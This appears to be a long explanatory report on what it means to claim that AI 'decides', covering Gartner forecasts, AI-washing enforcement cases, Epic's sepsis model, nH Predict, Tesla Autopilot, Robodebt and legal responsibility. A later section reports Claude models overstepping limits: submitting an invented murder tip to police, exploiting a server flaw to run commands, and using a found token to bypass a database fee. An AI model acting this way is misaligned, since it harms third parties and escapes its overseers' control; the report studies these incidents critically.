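A good result high in the table doesn't guarantee one lower down. A model may diagnose well from a record that a doctor has written, but a patient may not know which symptoms to mention. A clinician may also ignore good advice. Adam Rodman, a senior researcher on the *Science* study, said the result doesn't mean "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care" (Narang, 2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*).

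In the Kenyan trial, giving GPT-4o's alerts to the participating clinicians had at most a modest effect on how patients were doing two weeks later. This doesn't show that GPT-4o gives poor advice, since experts approved of most of its alerts.

Trials with patients give a clinic the best evidence on whether to buy a tool, but they are slow. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and its results came out almost a year later. By then OpenAI had released much better models than GPT-4o. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. A clinic that wants to switch to a newer model can't wait for a trial that size each time. It could test the new model on old records within days, and then watch whether its own staff act on the model's alerts.

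## What companies and commentators claim when they say that AI decides

A clinic usually reads a seller's description of a tool long before it sees any trial results. If the description says "Our AI makes decisions", nobody can test the claim as written, because it could mean several things.

### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose a company tells employers, "Our AI decides whom to interview." It might be claiming any of the following:

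- The software selects some applicants over others.
- The software sends the invitations without anyone's approval.
- The software weighs reasons for and against each applicant.
- The software selects as well as an experienced recruiter.
- The employer no longer has to answer for the selection.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| It selects options | Whether a different output would change who gets an interview | The software produces a score |
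| It acts without approval | A count of everyone who enters, checks or corrects cases, including contractors | The customer's own staff rarely step in |
| It weighs reasons | Whether changing one relevant fact shifts the choice in the right direction | The software writes a sensible explanation |
| It matches an expert | A blind comparison with experts on the same cases, including what the errors cost | A high accuracy figure with no human comparison |
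| It takes over responsibility | A law or contract that settles who answers for mistakes | Any test of how good the software is |

A system can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the others. A thermostat acts without approval but doesn't weigh options. OpenAI's o1 found the right diagnosis in patients' records more often than two doctors did, but nobody acted on its answers. Choosing perfectly wouldn't make software responsible for its choices. A contract can settle whether an employer or the software's seller pays for a mistake, but it doesn't bind a rejected applicant who never signed it.

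### Decision intelligence

The technology research and advisory company Gartner promotes the term "decision intelligence", which it describes as combining data, analytics and AI into "decision flows" that "support and automate complex judgements" (Gartner, 2025). At a bank, such a flow might fetch an applicant's records, estimate the risk, refuse the clearest cases and send the rest to a clerk. The term is useful because it covers the whole process, including the clerk. But it covers both supporting a judgment and automating it, and only automation implies that the software acts without approval.

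The same ambiguity affects Gartner's forecast that AI agents will have "augmented or automated" half of all business decisions by 2027. For a company that makes 1,000 decisions a month, the forecast would be true if software made 500 of them alone, or if software made 10 alone and staff glanced at an AI summary before making another 490. It is also unclear what counts as one decision. A recruiter who invites five applicants and turns down 195 could be counted as making one decision or 200.

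Eight days later, Gartner (2025) forecast that by 2028 agentic AI (AI agents and products built on them) will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, up from 0% in 2024. This forecast is easier to test and is clearly about acting without approval, but the problem of counting decisions remains. The 0% must exclude older software, since banks' computers had been automatically blocking suspicious card payments for years.

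In March 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. A government would count whether it let an agent renew parking permits or settle most benefit claims, so the forecast estimates how many governments will use agents this way, but not how much they will hand over. Gartner also expects 70% of government agencies to require explanations and human involvement for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens by 2029. People would keep authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases, so Gartner is not predicting that AI will take over responsibility, as the headline alone might suggest.

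Companies' own answers also depend heavily on the wording. In a survey of 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) found that 75% were trying out, introducing or using some form of AI agent. Only 15% were even considering fully autonomous agents, which the survey defined as goal-driven tools that don't require human oversight. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the 15% is probably out of date. The gap still shows that buyers can't assume that a product called an "agent" works unsupervised.

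### Agent washing

Gartner calls it "agent washing" when companies sell chatbots, assistants and older automation as agents even though the products have no substantial new abilities. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real". Its announcement didn't explain how it reached that number, and Gartner earns money by advising companies on what to buy, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

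Gartner (2025) reported in October that 45% of marketing technology leaders who were trying or using vendors' agents said the agents fell short of the promised business performance. But half of the leaders also said their own organisations weren't technically ready for agents, so the vendors may not be entirely to blame.

Gartner (2026) makes a more useful version of the complaint about supply chain planning software. It says that truly autonomous planning would mean generating plans automatically, selecting the best one and carrying it out without human intervention. Generating and selecting plans is close to a broad decision in Moor's sense, and carrying them out adds the claim about approval. According to Gartner's analyst Jan Snoeckx, most current products instead interpret questions, make recommendations and hold conversations. He also said that any vendor claiming to automate the whole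 process before 2027 was overstating what is possible. A buyer can apply the three-part test to a product without accepting that sweeping judgment about a fast-moving field.

### A vendor's account of AI and loans

IBM sells AI software to businesses. In *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, Bonderud (2025) asks whether companies still need a person involved or "can AI make the call?" Bonderud gives the example of a financial firm that uses AI to evaluate credit scores and issue loans. In the best case, "AI approves loans" that the borrowers repay. In the worst case, the borrowers default and the firm has to take legal action. Bonderud presents the stakes as relatively low.

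According to the wording, the software selects an option. This suggests, without stating it, that nobody else approves the loan. Bonderud doesn't compare the software with human loan officers. The two outcomes also leave out applicants who were refused but would have repaid, and the stakes may be high for them.

Bonderud is more careful about responsibility. The article opens with the claim, attributed to a 1979 IBM training manual, that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. The conclusion follows only if nobody else can answer for the computer's decisions, but a company remains responsible for what it delegates to software. The worry is still reasonable. Guy Pearce, a consultant quoted in the article, warns that when everyone shares accountability, often nobody is accountable.

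The article also makes a sweeping claim in the other direction, that AI can't handle ethical dilemmas because such tools naturally seek the most efficient path. But a loan program minimises whatever people set it to minimise, which can include the harm of wrongly refusing someone. The claim may be true, but this reason doesn't establish it.

### Naming a program after the ability one hopes it has

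In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a researcher who does this assumes what he ought to prove, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott said the researcher should instead call the part "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the passage and applies the term "wishful mnemonics" to current AI.

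The agent software with a phase called "Decide" fails his test. If we rename the phase G0034, nobody would conclude that it compares options, because it only routes text that the model has already produced. Samuel's checkers program passes, because we can see from its code that it compares moves, whatever we call its parts.

Mitchell points out that researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure. When programs beat people on a "reading comprehension" test, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the test covered only a narrow kind of reading, and a program could sometimes find the answers through statistical shortcuts. Mitchell also objects to a remark by David Silver of DeepMind that AlphaGo, the company's Go program, "thought it would win" only towards the end of a match. This wording seems less serious, because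 AlphaGo does calculate its chance of winning and a reader who knows that can take the remark to refer to that number, though other readers may imagine that the program was doing much more.

Some recent critics want to change the vocabulary for language models too. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to calling the text that a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking", because they think these names give people false confidence in the answer. For example, DeepSeek's researchers highlighted an "aha moment", when their model wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a person says "aha" after a sudden change of mind, but the model's next step differs only in having one more token to process.

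The critics are right that the word "aha" isn't evidence of a realisation. But the model's activations change as it works through a problem, so something important may have changed before it wrote the word. The critics accept that writing such text improves models' answers, but they doubt that the text leads to the answer by logical steps a reader could check. The experiments on unfaithful reasoning give this doubt some support.

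Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) take a milder position in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They accept mental terms as shorthand if the speaker makes clear how much the terms cover, but they prefer descriptions of particular, proven abilities. For example, the company with the interview software could say that the software "ranks applicants and invites the top five". Freire and colleagues also cite work by Petersen and Almor, who found that describing AI systems as agents or as instruments affects how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators.

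### "It only predicts the next word"

People also make the opposite mistake. Someone might respond to o1's results on patients' records like this:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. Something that only predicts the next word can't diagnose illnesses.
3. Therefore, a language model can't diagnose illnesses.

If "only" in step 1 means that the model produces its text one token at a time, step 1 is true, but nothing supports step 2. If "only" means that the model can't do anything more impressive by producing text, step 1 assumes the conclusion.

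The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this kind of argument the "Redescription Fallacy" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). The fallacy is to deny that a system could have an ability because someone can describe its workings in less impressive terms. The same reasoning would imply that doctors can't diagnose illnesses because their brains only pass electrical and chemical signals. To find out whether o1 can name the right disease, we have to compare its answers with what the patients turned out to have.

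*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) describes two hypothetical models, one good at questions about baseball and the other at questions about baking. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why the baseball model is bad at telling you how to whisk an egg. The explanation also has to mention what each model has learned. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments, where next-token prediction doesn't explain why three models with different training behave differently.

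Grzankowski and colleagues also ask why anyone who reduces a model to a "next-token predictor" wouldn't go further and say that it only multiplies numbers, which is equally true. The natural reason to choose token prediction is that developers trained the model to do it, but they then trained it further to give useful answers, so by the same standard it is also a question answerer. The philosophers compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after its makers redesigned it for children. By contrast, many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the philosophers say it is still a water displacer because its makers developed it for that purpose and never reworked it for lubrication.

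This argument shows what developers have shaped a model to do, but not how well the model does it. A model trained to give medical advice, for example, may still give bad advice.

Answering the objection also doesn't show that a model weighs reasons. Millière and Buckner say that good performance isn't enough to establish an underlying ability, and that researchers also need evidence of how the model processes information internally. But to show that a model matches an expert, we mostly need a fair comparison of results. How the model produces words may matter more for responsibility, but as Keshet's argument shows, drawing a conclusion about responsibility from that process takes several further steps, some of them doubtful.

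### What a company has to be able to support

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, a requirement called substantiation. If a company advertises that its untested software picks the right candidate 95% of the time, it breaks this rule even if a later test confirms the figure. How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim, including how much harm would follow if it were false.

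The FTC can object to a claim because it is false or because the company had too little evidence for it. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, advises companies to separate what a product does now from what they hope it will do, because a claim in the present tense needs evidence about the current product. The same standard applies when the customer is another business. The National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, has also criticised productivity claims that rested on users' impressions rather than measurements.

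Regulators and lawyers call this kind of exaggeration "AI washing". The FTC brought 13 such cases from 2024 to May 2026, and seven of the last eight involved claims made to businesses, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026).

### Presto and the people who took the orders

Presto Automation sold a system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that the product eliminated "human order taking". But the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that people entered every order in the first version of Presto's own technology (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). Software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India then entered the order. In a later version,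 which Presto began testing in June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders went through without intervention, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff. If restaurant staff stepped in on 40 of 1,000 orders while workers abroad entered all 1,000, the "non-intervention" rate would be 96%, even though people handled every order. One executive complained internally that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". This slightly understated what the speech recognition did, but it was much more accurate than the filings.

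Presto had made the same claim about another company's technology before it used its own. The SEC found that Presto "did not have an adequate basis" for this earlier claim, because it didn't know in enough detail how much human help the other company's system needed. The SEC didn't find that the claim was false, so a lack of evidence can count against a company under investor law too. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to an order against further violations but paid no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, a blog about company directors' liability.

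Presto later promoted a version called Pure AI. Verdict Foodservice reported that it works without people behind the scenes and passes an order to restaurant staff only when it "determines" that it can't process the order. A restaurant could test this without settling whether software can determine anything. It could count how many orders the system hands over and how many it gets wrong without handing them over.

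### Air AI and the tool that couldn't make calls

Air AI sold business coaching and a conversational AI product that it said could replace sales and customer service staff. Its advertising, quoted in DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025), promised that the product could "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications" and needed no training or management. In August 2025, the FTC alleged that the product often couldn't place calls, schedule appointments or record an email address, and that customers had to write answers in advance for every possible question. DLA Piper thought this might be the first consumer protection case about the marketing of AI agents.

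Most of the charges, however, were about money. The FTC (2025) said that Air AI had promised large earnings and refunds that it rarely paid, and that some customers lost as much as $250,000. CFO Dive puts the total customers paid at roughly $19 million.

A settlement the FTC announced in March 2026 bans Air AI and its owners from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence. It includes an $18 million judgment, but because the defendants couldn't pay it, they owe only $50,000. Because the case settled, no court ruled on what the product could do.

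### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 error rate

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is false or misleading output. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate", and said that at least four large Texas hospitals had been using its products. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate.

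Supporting such a low rate takes a lot of checking. If severe errors really occurred in one of every 100,000 summaries, the chance of finding none in n independent summaries would be

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

The chance of a clean record over 100,000 summaries is about 37%, so such a record would be weak evidence that the rate was any lower. The chance falls to 5% only at about 300,000 summaries. The reviewers would also have to notice every severe error.

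The figure also means little until we know what it counts. If a summary contains 50 statements and one statement in 100,000 is severely wrong, then about one summary in 2,000 contains a severe error. A busy hospital might produce 2,000 summaries in a few days. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the settlement requires Pieces to clearly disclose what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them.

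### Why the FTC reversed its order against Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could draft product reviews. In 2024 the FTC argued that people could use it to produce false reviews, and Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the service. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. Inside Privacy reports that the FTC concluded that the facts in its complaint didn't amount to a violation and that the order burdened innovation without benefiting consumers. The FTC was reviewing earlier orders, as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan required.

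The reversal didn't relax the rules on exaggerated claims, because the case against Rytr was about what customers might do with the product, not whether it worked as advertised. In a statement quoted by Wiggin and Dana, another law firm, the FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do.

The FTC did so in May 2026, in a case against three marketing companies. They allegedly told small businesses that an AI tool called "Active Listening" picked up conversations through smart devices and used them to target advertisements. According to DLA Piper, the FTC alleged that the companies used no such tool and were reselling email lists. It also charged two of them with supplying the misleading sales material that the third used. Unlike Rytr, which had supplied a tool that someone else could use to deceive people, these two companies had allegedly written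 the deceptive claims themselves.

### Why these cases rarely turn on the word "decides"

None of these cases depended on whether software can decide. The FTC asks how a reasonable customer would understand an advertisement, so a company can't protect itself just by choosing a vague word. If employers would take "Our AI decides whom to interview" to mean that nobody on their staff has to read applications, the company needs evidence for that. But the company can reply that it meant only that the software selects applicants, which is easy to show. A regulator can challenge "eliminates human order taking" much more easily, because investigators can show that people took the orders.

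Air AI's advertising used the word "autonomously", which is nearly as vague as "decides". The FTC didn't need to define autonomy to challenge the claim, because a product that often can't place a call doesn't meet any definition of it.

A claim that software weighs reasons would be harder to challenge, since researchers disagree about what would prove it. The claim also has to matter to the people who rely on it. A restaurant that gets the right orders may not care how the software arrived at them, but an employer might care more about how software assesses applicants. If a company advertised that its software "considers each applicant's full work history before deciding", investigators could check whether the software uses the full history without settling what "deciding" means.

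## What happens when decision-making ability is overstated

A customer who believes an exaggerated claim about AI may lose more than the price of the product, because its staff may change how they work. The usual worry about overstated decision-making describes a sequence:

1. Someone claims that a system decides well, so people rely on it.
2. Because they rely on it, they remove checks or keep them only as a formality.
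3. The same system handles every case, so its errors repeat at scale.
4. When someone complains, nobody can say who made the decision.

When one program replaces many people, a single mistake can affect every case and be harder to notice. Suppose 50 clerks each have a 2% chance of misreading a new rule. On average one of them will, and a colleague may notice that her results look odd. If a single program replaces them, and its programmers have the same 2% chance of misreading the rule, the expected number of wrong cases is the same. But if the programmers do misread it, every case is wrong, and there are no correct results from other clerks to compare them with.

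Even when harm follows an exaggerated claim, the claim may not have caused it. That depends on whether people would have acted differently if they had known the truth. A hospital might not have bought a warning system if it had known that most of the warnings were false. But a manager who mainly wants to save money might use a poor system anyway.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5.

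In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the threshold the researchers used, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Only 843 of the alerts (12%) were right, so a doctor would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Epic replied that the researchers hadn't allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model.

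*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives several possible reasons for the gap. One is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a high score could partly reflect what the doctor knew.

Hospitals installed the model, but doctors still decided whom to treat. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. The likely harms were wasted time and less attention to later alerts. Nobody has shown how many patients, if any, became sicker because of the model, and no court or regulator has held Epic liable for it.

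Epic released a second version in 2022, which it can adjust to each hospital's past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on more than 227,000 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the results were about as good as Epic had reported, or better.

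Most alerts would still be false, even at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the AUROC was highest. About 180 of every 10,000 patients in the analysis there had sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of them, the model would correctly flag 108 patients and wrongly flag roughly 390, about 4% of the other 9,820, so only about one alert in five would be right. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or receive far too many alerts.

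By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 still used the original.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance funded by the US government, mostly for people over 65. A program called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, for example in a nursing home. In November 2023, patients and bereaved families sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth. They alleged that the companies used these estimates to stop paying for care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. Gene Lokken's family said it had to pay about $150,000 for his care in the last year of his life.

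No court has decided whether these allegations are true. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions.

The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes how posts repeating that figure as breaking news spread in September 2026. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is likely too high.

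The surviving claims don't depend on the error rate. Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), reports that the judge held that federal law displaced several state-law claims but let the contract claims proceed. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs point to plan documents, which said that clinicians would make the coverage decisions. The alleged overstatement is therefore about the clinicians' role, not the program's ability. Presto similarly overstated its software's role by leaving out the workers who entered the orders.

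If a clinician signed each denial after only glancing at the estimate, the court may have to rule on whether the clinician made the decision. The complaint alleges that employees had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, or about five hours for a 20-day stay. If that is true, the clinicians had formal authority to decide but little freedom to depart from the prediction.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about the program, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The two sides were still preparing their evidence in September, when a *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

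### Tesla's "Autopilot"

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, while the driver has to keep watching the road. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) quotes Tesla's marketing from 2021, which said the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A Tesla video from 2016 said the car was driving itself. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the footage later turned out to be staged.

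California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla over wording alone. In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's conclusion that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. Electrek (2026) reports that the judge wrote that the naming continued a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The DMV gave Tesla 60 days to fix the problem or have its licence to sell cars in the state suspended for 30 days. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

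In the Florida case, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo in April 2019 with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

In August 2025 a federal jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. It held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, with support from business groups including the Washington Legal Foundation. The foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing bad enough to deserve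 punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July.

It is harder to say how much the wording contributed to the crash. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and thought the car would brake for an obstacle. His testimony is direct evidence that he overestimated it, though a driver who has killed someone has a reason to remember it that way. Tesla replied that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed, and that no car available at the time would have prevented the crash.

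The jury held Tesla liable for a defective design and for failing to warn drivers, not for false advertising. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and should have monitored their attention better. Those safeguards might have prevented the crash even if McGee had believed all of the marketing. An accurate name alone might not have kept him alert, because drivers learn to stop paying attention when a system works well on most trips.

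### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it said it had overpaid. The software, which didn't use machine learning, took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each two-week period.

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She correctly reports no income and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The software spreads her annual income of $26,000 evenly across the year, at $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $300 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid by $350 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $4,550 altogether, although she owes nothing.

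The average is calculated correctly, but it can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department had used averaging before, though "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the Law Society Journal. Under Robodebt, staff no longer had to get payslips from employers before raising a debt. If people couldn't produce old payslips, the department often treated the average as proof against them.

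The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. People told the later inquiry that they were afraid when debt collectors contacted them, and some families linked relatives' suicides to the scheme.

In 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging income was invalid. In 2020 it settled a class action for about A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). According to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024), the inquiry found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income.

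The Robodebt inquiry recommended, in a sealed chapter, that individuals be referred for civil and criminal action (JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission said it would investigate six people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

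A better description of the software would probably not have prevented this, because officials and ministers already had an accurate account of what averaging could do. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, and the public criticised the scheme heavily from 2016. It continued for years because it was expected to save money.

### Claude's false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

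Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case in October, along with several others. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

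The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable" and said it took the case very seriously (ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026).

In other cases, more capable models got around obstacles. When Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool on a university's website, it found a flaw in a program there and used it to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to search a database without paying the fee. Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. It judged their real-world impact minimal.

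These are mostly Anthropic's findings about its own models. The police confirmed receiving the tip, and Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved, but outsiders can't tell how many similar actions the company missed. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent checks.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

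The closest thing to an overstatement behind the false tip was an assumption in the test's design, not an advertisement. The assumption was that a model told to avoid "anything destructive" would know not to send invented evidence to the police. A person given the same instructions would almost certainly have known. But even a careful person can make mistakes on thousands of websites, so the more basic error was letting the model act on real sites without anyone checking what it submitted.

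### How much of the harm came from overstatement

| Case | Whether a claim increased reliance | What happened to the checks | Main cause of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version | Probably, since many hospitals installed it without their own tests | Doctors still decided, but had to deal with many false alerts | Overstated accuracy, though nobody has measured the harm to patients |
| nH Predict | Not established | Allegedly, staff had to stay close to the estimate | Cost-cutting, if the allegations are true |
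| Tesla | Yes, by the driver's own account | The driver stopped watching the road | The driver's inattention, then design and wording |
| Robodebt | Officials treated an average as proof | Staff stopped collecting evidence, and recipients had to disprove debts | An unlawful policy that promised savings |
| Claude's false tip | No public claim was involved | Nobody reviewed submissions, and monitoring missed the tip for 72 days | The design of the test |

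None of the cases perfectly fits the sequence from claim to harm. Robodebt best matches the middle steps, because the software removed a human check and repeated the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, but few people outside the government believed the averages were reliable. Epic's case shows the first step most clearly, but doctors were still allowed to ignore the alerts.

Overstating an AI system's ability seems to do the most damage when the buyer can't easily see the system's errors. A restaurant soon notices when a system gets orders wrong, but a hospital that misses a case of sepsis may not know whether a better model would have caught it, so the hospital depends much more on the seller's figures.

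### Whether anyone is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap":

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control a machine that changes its behaviour by learning.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

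Matthias thought society must either stop using these machines or accept that some harm will be nobody's responsibility. Step 3 is plausible for current systems, and Keshet's argument about language models would support it.

Step 1 is the weakest. We blame someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground, even though she couldn't know which child it would bite, because she knew it might bite someone and could have kept it on a lead. Similarly, nobody at Anthropic could have predicted a false tip about a particular murder. But they could have predicted that a model filling in forms on random websites would eventually send one with real consequences, and they controlled whether it had access to those sites. In 2015 the philosopher Deborah Johnson made a related argument that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people choose how to design these machines and how to assign responsibility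 for them.

Some harm will happen even after every reasonable precaution, as a defender of Matthias could point out. A company might test a medical model on a million cases, monitor it closely and tell doctors about its limits, and the model might still give one patient fatal advice for a reason nobody could have found. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same is true when an unprecedented storm destroys a well-built bridge, so this gap in responsibility isn't unique to learning machines, although they may make such cases more common.

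None of the five cases clearly has this kind of gap. Robodebt's rule was simple enough to check by hand. Responsibility was hard to assign because so many ministers, managers and lawyers had contributed that each could point to someone else, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. An inquiry with 115 witnesses worked out much of who had done what, but ordinary people disputing a debt of a few thousand dollars can't start an inquiry like that.

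The opposite mistake is to blame whichever person was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. McGee deserved much of the blame, but if Tesla had received none, it would have had less reason to change the design.

### Who has to pay

A court can make someone pay without settling who deserves blame. In many places, a dog's owner must compensate a person the dog bites, even if the owner was careful. The law can treat companies that use AI the same way. Courts can already make them pay for breaking a contract, selling a defective product, failing to take reasonable care or misleading customers.

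A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, but the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

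That case was easy because a single company ran the chatbot and the passenger had saved a screenshot of the conversation. When a hospital uses one company's model inside another company's software, a patient may have to prove which of them made the mistake, without access to the code or the records. New European Union rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, make this somewhat easier. They treat software as a product and let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in difficult cases, presume that a product was defective.

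Stricter liability gives companies a reason to test their systems, but it can also make them withdraw useful ones. A hospital is much more likely to be sued because its AI system harmed a patient than because it didn't buy a system that would have saved one.

### The cost of not using a better system

Withholding a system also causes harm if it decides better than the people who would otherwise decide. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody knows which individuals a better decision would have helped.

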